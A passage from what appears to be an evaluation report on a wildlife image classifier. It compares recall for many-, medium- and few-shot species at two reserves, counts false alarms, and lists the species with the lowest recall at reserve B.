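| Medium | 74 (67 to 81) | 60 (52 to 68) | −14 (−20 to −8) | 81% |
| Few | 52 (39 to 65) | 31 (17 to 46) | −21 (−32 to −10) | 60% |
| All species | 72 (67 to 76) | 57 (51 to 63) | −15 (−19 to −10) | 80% |

The weighted averages of the group scores match the overall scores. For reserve B, the average is 0.3 × 79 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 31 = 57. In log-odds, many-, medium- and few-shot species lose 0.67, 0.64 and 0.88 respectively. Few-shot species therefore lose the most on all three measures, although their interval overlaps those of the other groups.

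Recall doesn't measure false alarms within a group, so the report also counts them. The model gave a few-shot label to 28 of the 1,400 images of other species at reserve A (2.0%) and to 43 of 1,240 at reserve B (3.5%).

The four species with the lowest recall at reserve B are:

| Species | Group | Training images | Correct at A | Correct at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Few | 11 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
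| 38 | Few | 5 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 40 | Few | 4 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 22 | Medium | 41 | 32 of 50 | 5 of 40 |

Species 40 was already hard to recognise at reserve A, so its result at B is weak evidence about the effect of the new domain. Species 22 is the clearest failure. It has 40 test images, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 13%, but it isn't in the few-shot group.
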